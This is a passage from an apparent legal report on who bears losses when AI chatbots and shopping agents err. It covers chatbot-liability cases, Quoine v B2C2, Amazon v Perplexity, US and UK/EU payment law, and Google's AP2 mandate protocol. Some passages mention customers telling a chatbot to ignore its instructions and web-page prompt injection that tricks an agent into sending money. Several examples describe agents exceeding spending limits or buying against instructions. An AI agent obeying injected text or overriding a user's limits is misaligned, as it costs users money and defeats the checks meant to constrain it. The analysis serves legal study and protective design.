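Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's words and the Chinese company did not, mostly because the facts differed. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own refund policy, which customers would expect the airline to know. Liang's chatbot was answering a question about somebody else's university, and then offered him 100,000 yuan, which had nothing to do with anything the company sold. A librarian who made a reader the same offer would not bind the library either. Moffatt had also lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer. Both cases depended partly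 on whether the company had taken reasonable care, and only the Chinese company produced convincing evidence that it had.

They do differ on how far people should check what a chatbot tells them. Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to compare one part of a website with another. The Hangzhou court gave weight to the company's warnings, and one of its senior judges, commenting alongside Song and Wu's report, urged the public to verify AI answers elsewhere. A German court came closer to Rivers's view in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", as Schneier and Sanders (2026) explain in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*. In another German case, a consumer association sued over false statements by a medical practice's chatbot. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify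 GmbH* (2026) reports that the parties have permission to take the case to Germany's highest civil court.

If other courts apply the Hangzhou court's first reason broadly, so that an AI system can never be a messenger or an agent, a seller that receives an order from someone's shopping agent might have no contract with anybody. The second reason suggests a way to avoid this, because it allows for people who use a model as a tool to communicate their intentions. An office manager who tells an AI agent to buy toner is doing that, and so, arguably, is a shop that lets a chatbot quote prices. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University whose comments also accompany the report, notes that the court considered the user agreement, trade practice and ordinary expectations, all of which could be different in a case about shopping.

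### What the people behind the software knew

In a much older American case, a company lost because its staff had information that its computer did not. Alfred Bockhorst let his State Farm car insurance lapse in August 1969. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October he had an accident that killed a pedestrian. Later that morning he posted a cheque for six months' premium and told State Farm's local agent what had happened. The agent sent the cheque to the regional office but didn't mention the accident, or that he had received the payment only at about 1 p.m. The company's computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., before the accident. State Farm waited until 18 November to tell Bockhorst that he was not covered. By the time the dispute went to court, he was facing a claim for more than $10,000.

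In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company, a Corporation v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held State Farm to a policy that its computer had reinstated. State Farm argued that the reinstatement was the unavoidable result of a computer process. The judges replied that if a computer "does not think like a man, it is man's fault," because it follows the information and directions that people give it.

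That line is broader than the ground of the decision, which was waiver, the deliberate surrender of a known right. An adjuster and a claims superintendent knew about the accident by 6 October, four days before the reinstatement notice went out, and the court attributed knowledge held in State Farm's departments to the company as a whole. If nobody at State Farm had known, the company could have argued that it had not deliberately given up a right. Bockhorst had also been honest, and the court distinguished his case from those in which customers hid a loss until the insurer had issued the policy.

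For a business with an AI agent, the lesson about knowledge may be more useful than the one about computers. Suppose the toner agent reports its $640 order to the accounts department, and the supplier ships a week later. The council could not easily argue that the office manager never saw the report.

Deciding what a company knew is harder if nobody was aware of the transaction until it was over. Singapore's highest court, the Court of Appeal, had to do this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, on which B2C2 traded using its own software. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed its own orders. Quoine's chief technical officer estimated that the company accounted for about 98% of the exchange's market-making trades, which come from standing offers to buy and sell that keep a market active. Quoine's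 new orders stopped, and its existing ones ran down over the next six days.

Two customers had borrowed ether, a cryptocurrency. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price. The offer came from B2C2, whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether so that B2C2's software could keep running if there were too few orders to work from. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades at roughly 250 times that price, the exchange took about 3,093 bitcoin from the two customers' accounts and gave them about 309 ether, which would normally have cost around 12 bitcoin. The customers did not have enough bitcoin, so their balances became negative.

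Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, since the exchange's terms made a completed order irreversible. Quoine replied that the trades were void for mistake because nobody would knowingly have paid such a price. The sellers in the hare-skins case had won on the same doctrine.

Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. The programs had made valid contracts even though no person knew of them in advance. To decide what B2C2 knew, the majority looked at what Boonen had in mind when he wrote the program, and at anything he or whoever ran it had learned before the trades. This approach suited the software because it was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. The question was whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that his price "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake", and had set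 out to exploit this. His choice of price was opportunistic but not sinister, since the trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the system running and protect B2C2 from unexpected events.

The majority also thought that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because they were mistaken about how the exchange would behave and not about the terms of the contract. The programs had set the price as designed.

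Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, objected that this test ignored the trades themselves and the state of the market, which a court would normally consider. He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own reaction answered that question, since Boonen emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance would have allowed the trades to be undone because the error was obvious and nobody had relied on them in the meantime.

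The majority's test fits AI agents poorly. An agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same request on different days, and its developers cannot foresee most of the purchases it will make. The trial judge had expected the law to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own. Suppose a shop lists $900 televisions at $9 by mistake, and an AI agent orders ten while its user is asleep. A person who did this probably could not hold the shop to that price, because they must have noticed the error. But if the provider did not design the agent to look for pricing errors, there might be nobody with the necessary knowledge under the majority's test. Mance's test would let the shop cancel. It would also make contracts less certain. That is a serious objection on an exchange where thousands of trades may depend on one another, but a weaker one for a shop that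 has not yet shipped the televisions.

The judgment also helps sellers less than it seems to when they want to enforce an order that exceeded a user's limit. The majority held the traders to what their programs did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". An AI agent that ignores a $500 ceiling has acted outside its parameters, and the court did not have to decide whether the user would still be bound. Mance came closer to that question when he doubted whether the exchange had apparent authority to commit a customer to handing over bitcoin that the customer did not own, but he did not pursue the point because nobody had argued it.

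### An 80% discount

On 6 February 2026, an anonymous user of a British legal advice forum wrote that an AI chat assistant had created an 80% discount and offered it to a customer, who placed an order worth more than £8,000. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article about apparent authority in customer service, cites the post and argues that a business should stand behind what its chatbot says. The post is weak evidence and describes a dispute rather than a court ruling, but other shops could easily face the same problem.

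The shop might not need to discuss authority. Online shops often state in their terms that an order is only an offer from the customer, which the shop accepts when it sends the goods. If this shop had such a term, it could cancel the order and return the money. Otherwise the customer would have to show that they reasonably believed, because of something the shop had done, that the chatbot could grant the discount.

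By putting a chatbot on its website, a shop suggests that the chatbot can answer questions about its goods, and probably that the prices it quotes are right. A customer who receives a 10% discount code has little reason to doubt it, because shops often offer them. An 80% code is much more surprising. It could still be genuine in a clearance sale, but on an £8,000 order it would leave the shop with £1,600, and a sensible customer might wonder whether anyone had approved that. If the checkout also accepted the code and took the payment, it would be more reasonable for the customer to believe the discount was genuine, since a second part of the shop's system had confirmed the price.

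A price can be so extreme that it shows a mistake. The Singapore judges explained in *Quoine* that a court can infer what a buyer actually knew from what a reasonable person in the same position would have known, and that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. If a chatbot offers a new car for $1, the buyer cannot plausibly claim to have believed the offer was genuine. Because the buyer is a person, the court does not need to examine a programmer's state of mind.

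How the customer obtained the discount also matters. Bargaining is not dishonest, and a shop that lets its chatbot negotiate can hardly complain when customers try. But a customer who spends an hour pressing the chatbot for a lower price knows that the discount came from persistence and that the shop may not approve it. The shop's case is stronger still if the customer tells the chatbot to ignore its instructions, because that customer evidently suspects that the shop has set a limit and is trying to get past it. Such a customer is in much the same position as the ship buyers in *Armagas*, who knew that the vice-president could not normally agree to a three-year charter.

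In June 2026 a car dealer withdrew a buy-back offer that its chatbot had made. Dealers buy used cars every day, so a customer would have less reason to question such an offer than an 80% discount. The customer's case would be good if the price was close to the car's market value, but weaker if the price was far above that or if the customer knew the dealer always inspects a car before agreeing to buy it.

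### A shop that refuses the agent

*Amazon v Perplexity* instead concerns whether a user's permission is enough to let an AI agent use a shop's website without the shop's consent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can sign in to a user's Amazon account and buy things at the user's direction. Amazon complained that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California statute. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that a district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. In the court's view, Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if users had given theirs.

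The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. It held that the assistant was "a tool, not a person", so the users were the ones who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity was therefore unlikely to have broken either statute. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminally liable for using an AI agent. They described their ruling as narrow and left open whether Perplexity was liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort.

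Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The assistant could therefore keep shopping at Amazon while the lawsuit returned to the district court.

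The ruling supports DeMott's view that an AI agent is its user's instrument. If signing in to Amazon is the user's act, it is natural to treat the order that follows as the user's act too. But the judges were interpreting the word "access" in a statute and did not decide who must pay for an order.

They also relied on the fact that users reached Amazon through their own computers. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider helps its users. He recalls a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the case, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. The actions of an agent that has its own computer, such as OpenAI's dot, may be easier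 to attribute to the provider than those of an assistant in the user's browser.

Amazon can still control access through its agreements with customers, as the Ninth Circuit noted in a footnote. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue the users. If its terms forbid AI agents, customers who use one might lose their accounts or be sued for breach of contract, even if they approved every purchase.

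## Who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a payment it should not have made?

A card purchase involves both the user's contract with the seller and the user's account with the bank or card issuer that pays. If an AI agent spends $900 on a record player for a user who set a limit of $500, contract and agency law determines whether the user owes the shop $900, and payment law determines whether the bank can charge the user's account.

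Whether the user authorised the payment and whether the order binds the user are separate questions. A bank might refund a $900 payment because it was unauthorised, which roughly means that the account holder did not consent to it. If the order still bound the user, the shop could sue for the price. Alternatively, the user may have authorised the payment but have no contract with the shop. The bank then owes nothing, and the user has to recover the money from the shop, which may be abroad or out of business.

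Consumers usually prefer to claim from the bank, because it can pay and must deal with the claim by legal deadlines. Their claims therefore depend largely on the definition of "unauthorised", which in the United States varies by type of card.

### Credit and debit cards in the United States

Regulation Z, which implements the federal Truth in Lending Act, limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the big card networks waive that amount. But use is unauthorised only if someone other than the cardholder used the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit from it.

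A federal appeals court applied this definition in *Towers World Airways v PHH Aviation Systems* (1991), where a pilot exceeded the limits on his use of a company's card. Towers had a card for buying jet fuel and let a pilot from another company use it for flights carrying Towers executives. The pilot also charged about $89,000 of fuel for other customers' charter flights. Towers had to pay because giving him the card gave him apparent authority to buy fuel, and the sellers could not tell which flights Towers had approved. The court distinguished this from cases where someone obtains a card through theft, loss or fraud.

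The official commentary on Regulation Z takes the same approach. If a cardholder gives a card to a relative or co-worker who then exceeds the authority given, the cardholder is liable until they tell the issuer that this person may no longer use the card.

Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it had no actual authority, even if they had apparent authority, and the consumer received no benefit. This definition is more protective of the user, but it excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device", which is a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The exclusion lasts until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) expressly includes a username and password in its definition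 of an access device.

Regulation E, which implements a 1978 statute, is written as if a person or an organisation makes the transfer, and an AI agent is neither. The rule could be read in two ways, and the consumer bears the loss under both. If the agent is the consumer's tool, the consumer made the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. If the provider made the transfer using a password that the consumer had supplied, the exclusion for anyone to whom the consumer gave access applies. According to Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone to whom the customer gave access.

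Wallets complicate the second argument. Because ChatGPT Wallet pays with a stand-in card number, a user could argue that they never gave the provider an access device. The bank would reply that the user set up the wallet to let the agent pay, and that a stand-in number is just another means of access. The bank's argument looks stronger, at least where the user approved the payment.

The user must also have received no benefit from the payment. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), a US law firm, expects this to make it harder for consumers to dispute an agent's purchases. Someone who keeps the record player has plainly benefited, while someone who returns it unopened has a better case. The firm also asks whether a consumer might have been fraudulently induced to share payment details on the understanding that the agent would not buy 260 of anything. That could matter because Regulation E's commentary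 treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the access device by fraud. But a provider that honestly overestimates its product has probably not committed fraud.

### Overspending, misreading and theft

The agent that spent $900 had permission to use the card but exceeded it. The user is in much the same position as Towers and probably cannot make the card issuer bear the loss. The result is probably the same with a debit card, but there the reason is that the user gave the agent access to the account and had not told the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments.

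A user has an even weaker claim when the agent misreads an instruction. Suppose a user asks for "two of the usual" and the agent orders two cases of coffee instead of two bags. The agent had authority to buy coffee and to interpret the request, so the payment looks authorised under either regulation. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* quotes Aaron Painter, who runs the identity-checking company Nametag: "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility."

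The rules are different if a criminal steals the password that the user gave to an agent, because the user did not give it to the criminal. Under Regulation E, the user's loss is normally limited to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft. It can rise to $500 after that, and there is no limit on later transfers that the bank could have prevented if the user had reported the first ones within 60 days of receiving the statement. Under the commentary on Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes nothing if someone merely types the stolen card number into a website, because the issuer has no way of identifying who is using it.

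An attacker could hide instructions in a web page that trick an agent into sending money, using access that the user willingly gave it. The user can argue that the attacker caused the payment, while the bank can reply that the user's own agent made it. The commentary's rule on fraud fits this case badly because the attacker never obtained the access device. A court that wanted to protect the user could treat the attacker as the person who made the transfer. Otherwise the same theft would cost the user $50 if the attacker copied a password, but possibly the whole balance if the attacker tricked the agent.

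Both statutes require the bank or card issuer to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. This gives consumers limited help, because a bank has proved most of its case once it shows that the user connected the agent. But the bank may not be able to show even that. Banking sources told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that many banks generally cannot tell whether the user directed an agent's actions in an account. One executive said it was also hard to distinguish an agent that a customer had let in from one that had gained access without permission.

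### The banks rewrite their terms

In the autumn of 2026 several large American banks changed their terms to deal with outside AI agents. According to the summary in Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), from 24 November the bank may treat requests made through an outside AI tool as if they came from the customer, and it may also block particular tools. Colliander reports that the full terms make customers responsible even when an agent exceeds its mandate, and that the bank accepts no duty to check what the agent is authorized to do.

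Wells Fargo's previous agreement already held customers responsible for everything done by the people they appointed to use their accounts, including transactions the customers "did not want or intend". The bank has in effect extended that rule to software.

The new terms also require customers to withdraw an agent's permission in good time, keep proof that they did so, and show it to the bank on request. They remain responsible until the bank hears from them. This part of the terms attracted more attention. A spokesperson told American Banker, in a report summarised by Colliander, that the bank cannot always see customers give or withdraw permission because they can do so outside its systems. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if the customer can prove that they told the agent to stop, but it carries on.

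Under Regulation E, the customer's responsibility ends when the bank has notice, so telling only the agent is not enough. The regulation does not require the customer to prove that the agent received the message too. If Wells Fargo refused a refund only because a customer lacked that proof, the refusal would be hard to defend, since consumers cannot sign away their rights under the statute. Both Wells Fargo's and JPMorgan Chase's terms apply only as far as the law allows.

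*Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) sums up the banks' position as telling customers they are "on their own". JPMorgan's terms, changed on 27 October, forbid customers to give outsiders their login details, and those who let an external AI in anyway accept all the risks and losses. Citi's new terms make customers bear the harm even if the AI tool leaks their login details or is hacked. For consumers' accounts, that term seems to conflict with Regulation E, which limits losses from stolen passwords whether or not the customer was careless. The term could still discourage people from claiming. PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

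Other banks have preferred to restrict agents' access. Bank of America will limit it until the bank has worked out who is liable for the payments agents authorise, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). The bank thinks a person should approve money leaving an account.

The banks have reasons for caution besides their customers' safety. An agent could move idle cash to wherever it earns the most interest, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on that money would cost the three banks $47 billion a year. Colliander notes that Citi's restrictive terms do not cover its own AI agents. The banks' fear of fraud may still be sincere, but these interests are a reason to read their warnings about other companies' agents with some care.

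### When the user is a business

Businesses have less protection. The $50 limit for credit cards covers business cards too, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for an organisation's employees can agree on different terms with the organisation. Regulation E does not apply to business accounts.

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states have adopted, governs bank transfers by American businesses. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a payment that nobody authorised. The customer can shift the loss to the bank by proving that the order did not come from someone it had entrusted with payments, or from someone who got access through a source it controlled. A company could hardly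 prove this if its own AI agent sent the money.

The bank's procedure still has to be adequate. In *Patco Construction v People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a building company's login details to make six transfers worth $588,851. The bank's software had scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the scores or told the customer. A federal appeals court held that the procedure was not commercially reasonable. A bank that notices an AI agent behaving oddly and pays anyway may face the same argument.

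The town council in the toner example would gain little from any of these rules. Its agent overspent by $140 on a card the council had given it, so the council would have to take up the matter with the supplier or the provider.

### Consent in Britain and the European Union

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, and the Payment Services Regulations 2017 that put it into British law, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear the first £35 of the loss (€50 in the EU) if someone misused a lost or stolen card or password, and all of it if the customer was fraudulent or grossly negligent.

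These regulations have no equivalent of the American exclusion for people to whom the customer gave the card. A user who set a £500 limit can therefore argue that they never consented to a payment of £900. The bank will answer that the payment followed the agreed procedure, and may add that a customer who gives software their login details has been grossly negligent. Either answer may fail, because under the regulations a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove consent.

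British credit cards have a separate rule, under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. The cardholder is not liable for use by "another person not acting, or to be treated as acting," as the cardholder's agent. If an AI agent is legally neither a person nor an agent, this rule does not obviously protect the user, because no other person used the card.

Strong customer authentication makes some of these disputes less likely. When a customer pays online, the bank must usually check two of three things: something the customer knows, something they have, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. The bank must also tie the check to the amount and the payee, so a code for a £300 payment to one shop cannot approve £900 to another. If the bank fails to make a required check, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

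An agent cannot supply its user's fingerprint. It has to stop and ask the user, as ChatGPT Wallet and Muse do, or pay by a method that does not need a new check each time. Small payments and payments to payees the customer has listed as trusted can be exempt. A customer can also authenticate once and let a merchant take later payments under a standing agreement, as with many subscriptions. The check protects the user less as the agent makes more use of these methods.

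Another rule may help when an agent overspends. A customer who agrees to let a seller collect a payment, without fixing the exact amount, can claim a refund within eight weeks if the amount was more than they could reasonably have expected, given their previous spending and the circumstances. The drafters were thinking of bills from hotels and car-hire companies. A user who let an agent arrange payments to a shop could try to use the rule for an unexpectedly large bill, but the bank would object that the agent fixed the amount when it placed the order.

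The directive can also make a go-between share the loss. A licensed payment initiation service can start transfers from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent, and must have insurance or a similar guarantee. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a service, the bank refunds the customer first and then claims from the service if it was at fault. An AI provider that obtained a licence would come under these rules. A provider that logs in with the customer's password instead avoids them, and the customer may have to bear the loss.

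The EU is replacing much of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. The Commission proposed it in June 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on 27 November 2025. Much of the agreement concerns fraud. For example, banks will have to refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as their bank. The Commission's proposal would also have given customers eight weeks to claim refunds of payments that merchants take under standing agreements, as they already have for direct debits. The directive still applies until the regulation's transition period ends.

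British and European consumers often do not need to argue about consent, because they can cancel most online orders for goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, although they may have to pay for the return. The buyer of the record player could return it, whatever the agent's instructions were. But this right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, so it would not help Wagman's family with their holiday on the wrong weekend. American federal law gives online shoppers no general right of this kind.

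### A bank that has reason to doubt

In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court considered when a bank must question an instruction before it pays. Fraudsters had persuaded Fiona Philipp to send £700,000 from her account to the United Arab Emirates in two transfers. She argued that Barclays should have suspected fraud and delayed the payments. The court disagreed, holding that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's instructions promptly and that it does not have to judge whether they are wise. Philipp had given the instructions herself, so her authority was not in doubt.

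The position is different if somebody else gives the instruction for the customer. Lord Leggatt used the law of agency to explain earlier cases in which banks had faced claims for paying out money on the orders of company officers who were stealing it. An agent who is stealing from the principal has no actual authority to do so. The bank can normally rely on the agent's apparent authority, but not if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the agent is acting dishonestly. In that case, it must check with the customer before it pays. If it pays without checking and the agent had no authority, it has broken its duty to the customer.

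Some see AI agents as tools, while others would apply agency law to them. If the agent is a tool, its instruction is the customer's own, and the bank can follow it as Barclays followed Philipp's. If agency law applies by analogy, the bank must check when it has good reason to doubt that the customer allowed the payment. The earlier cases concerned dishonest people, but their reasoning rests on a lack of authority, so it could extend to software that exceeds a limit by mistake.

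On the second view, a bank that learns more about an agent's limits takes on more risk. If the bank has a record of a £500 ceiling and receives an order for £900, it cannot easily say that it had no reason for doubt. Wells Fargo's refusal to check agents' authority therefore makes commercial sense, although English law does not govern its accounts. Companies' suppliers had much the same problem under constructive notice, but a bank's computer can compare two numbers far more easily than a coke merchant could interpret an objects clause.

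British law now gives more help to people in Philipp's position. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most individuals whom a fraudster tricks into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The scheme does not cover card payments or purchases from an honest seller. It is unclear whether the scheme would help a user if the fraudster deceived only the user's software.

### Chargebacks and the provider's contract

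Under card network rules, a buyer can dispute a payment through a chargeback, in which the card issuer takes the money back from the seller's bank. The bank usually then takes it from the seller. The networks allow chargebacks for reasons such as fraud, goods that never arrived and goods that did not match their description. An agent's mistake fits none of these if the seller delivered what the agent ordered. If the user reports the purchase as fraud, the seller can respond with the order record, and the claim would probably fail because of the log that ChatGPT Wallet keeps of each approval.

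Regulation Z gives American credit card users an additional argument, because it lets them dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The user who returned the record player unopened can say that they never accepted it. The shop can reply that a buyer may not reject goods that match the order, so the dispute returns to whether the order bound the user. Regulation E offers no similar ground for debit cards. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

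Kiplinger reports that American Express is the only credit card provider that offers protection against incorrect AI purchases. For customers of other providers, Painter suggests, among other measures, giving the agent a separate account with a limited balance. This limits the size of the loss but does not change who bears it. New payment systems built for AI agents may offer less protection than cards, because card networks provide some of their protection voluntarily.

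If neither the seller nor the bank has to pay, the user can try to recover the loss from the provider, but the contract will usually be an obstacle. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) says that business suppliers typically offer software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and reliability, so the customer may bear the whole loss even after configuring the agent correctly. These contracts also tend to exclude lost profits and indirect losses, and to cap the supplier's total liability at the fees the customer paid. Under such a cap, a company that pays $3,000 a year for a purchasing agent could recover no more than $3,000 if the agent ordered $80,000 of stock that nobody needed.

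Consumer terms can be similar. OpenAI's general terms of use, as they stood in 2025, capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. For someone who pays $20 a month, the cap is $240. That would not cover the $400 by which the agent exceeded the limit on the record player, even if the user could show that OpenAI was at fault.

Courts may not enforce every such term. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* points out that US courts could reject a disclaimer placing all responsibility on users as unconscionable, meaning too one-sided to enforce. British consumers have firmer protection because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business to provide its services with reasonable care and skill, and does not let it exclude that duty. But the user would still have to show that the provider was careless, and an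 agent can misread an instruction even when its provider has been careful.

Large customers can bargain for better terms. Clifford Chance suggests higher liability caps, wider indemnities and rights to see the agent's logs, but accepts that buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not get them. Access to logs is useful even without a higher cap, because a customer who cannot find out why the agent spent the money will struggle to show that the provider was responsible.

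### Why product liability law does not cover an overspend

The EU's new Product Liability Directive appears to offer a way round these contracts. A person harmed by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, and the manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

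But the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used even partly for professional purposes. Claimants can also recover financial losses that result from a harm the directive covers. They cannot recover for financial loss alone, as the directive's recitals (the introductory notes that explain its purpose) expressly state.

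An agent that spends €900 instead of €500 has therefore caused no harm that the directive recognises. If the same agent deleted the user's family photographs, the user could claim the cost of restoring them. An agent that ordered the wrong part for a gas boiler might also make its provider liable if the boiler exploded, although the provider would probably argue that the installer was at fault. The directive gives providers very little reason to prevent overspending, although it does give them a reason to prevent dangerous purchases.

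### Who should pay?

On 19 November 2026, at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs American payment systems, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. Speakers also discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had allowed an agent to do, because a bank may see only what the agent spent.

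The attorney's view has much in its favour. Like Kolt's approach to liability, it puts the loss on the party that can test and change the software. A provider can also spread the cost of mistakes across all its users. But it is hard to decide when software has exceeded its instructions. An agent that ignores a $500 ceiling clearly has, but one that chooses a hotel 40 minutes from the beach may have followed a vague instruction reasonably well. If providers had to pay whenever users were disappointed, some users would blame the agent when they had changed their minds.

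Banks and providers have so far answered this question mainly through their contracts, which put the loss on the customer. Banks nevertheless acknowledge that there is a problem. In September, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents risked outpacing consumer protections (Revell, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, 2026). The Consumer Bankers Association, an American trade group, has published a white paper on whether existing protections are adequate. Meta, a provider, joined an industry coalition in June to present a white paper on liability and authority, as FS Vector announced in *Agentic Payments* (2026).

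Regulators have been cautious in public. In June, Kaitlin Asrow, New York's acting financial superintendent, said the state wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as the use of AI grows (Pizzolato, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*, 2026). That month Bill Foster, a member of Congress, worried about whether the law was certain enough for cases in which "a payment goes off the rails" (Bank Policy Institute, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Albu reports that officials have privately welcomed the banks' restrictions on agents and believe the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who is liable when they fail.

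A bank that blocks an agent prevents the loss, but one that lets the agent in and disclaims liability leaves the customer to pay. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that by early December regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on AI agents were unfair. Courts may rule on the question before regulators do. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect the growing use of agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

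## How do payment systems record and enforce an AI agent's limits?

A spending limit on an AI agent can block a payment that exceeds it and can help prove afterwards what the user allowed. Many limits do only one of these. The $2,000 ceiling on the town council's card would block a $3,000 order, but it is not evidence that the office manager allowed $640 for toner. The manager's instruction to spend no more than $500 is good evidence of what the manager allowed, but it cannot stop a payment if the bank and the supplier never see it.

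Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a case in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop's records show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All of these records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. The agent could check out because it still had access that the user might have approved weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never left the provider's systems.

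Several companies are therefore trying to attach the user's limit to the payment itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a detailed public example.

### A pair of shoes for $199

AP2 is a set of rules for the messages that agents, shops and payment companies exchange. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, relies on two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and by what method. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), a guide to using AP2 with a related shopping standard, describes the Checkout Mandate as protecting the business and the Payment Mandate as protecting the funds. Each mandate carries a digital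 signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the text.

The design does not depend on the AI model behaving well. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary software with fixed rules must carry out all the checks. The screen on which the user approves a mandate, which AP2 calls the trusted surface, must not depend on an AI model.

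In the documentation's sample purchase, an agent buys limited-edition gold trainers while the user is away. The agent turns the user's request into two open mandates, which set limits but do not yet refer to a particular order. The open Checkout Mandate names the shoes and the shop, and the open Payment Mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour. The trusted surface shows the mandates to the user and signs them after the user approves them with a fingerprint or a similar check. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them could not use them without the matching private key.

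The user can now leave. The agent finds the shoes for $199, and the shop sends a signed checkout that lists the item, the price, the delivery method and a 30-day return policy. The agent then signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate for this order. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code that would change if anyone altered a detail.

The agent sends the open and closed Payment Mandates to the credential provider, the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet. The credential provider checks the amount and the payee against the user's limits, and only then releases a payment token for this purchase. The card network may also check them. The agent passes the token and the Checkout Mandates to the shop, which must confirm that the order is the one it signed and that the user's limits allow both the shop and the items. The shop's payment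 processor then checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

If the only pair left cost $219, the credential provider would have to refuse the token, whatever the agent claimed about the user's wishes. If the agent chose silver shoes instead, the shop would have to refuse the order. The shop gains from making the sale, but if it ignored the limit, the signed records would show that it had.

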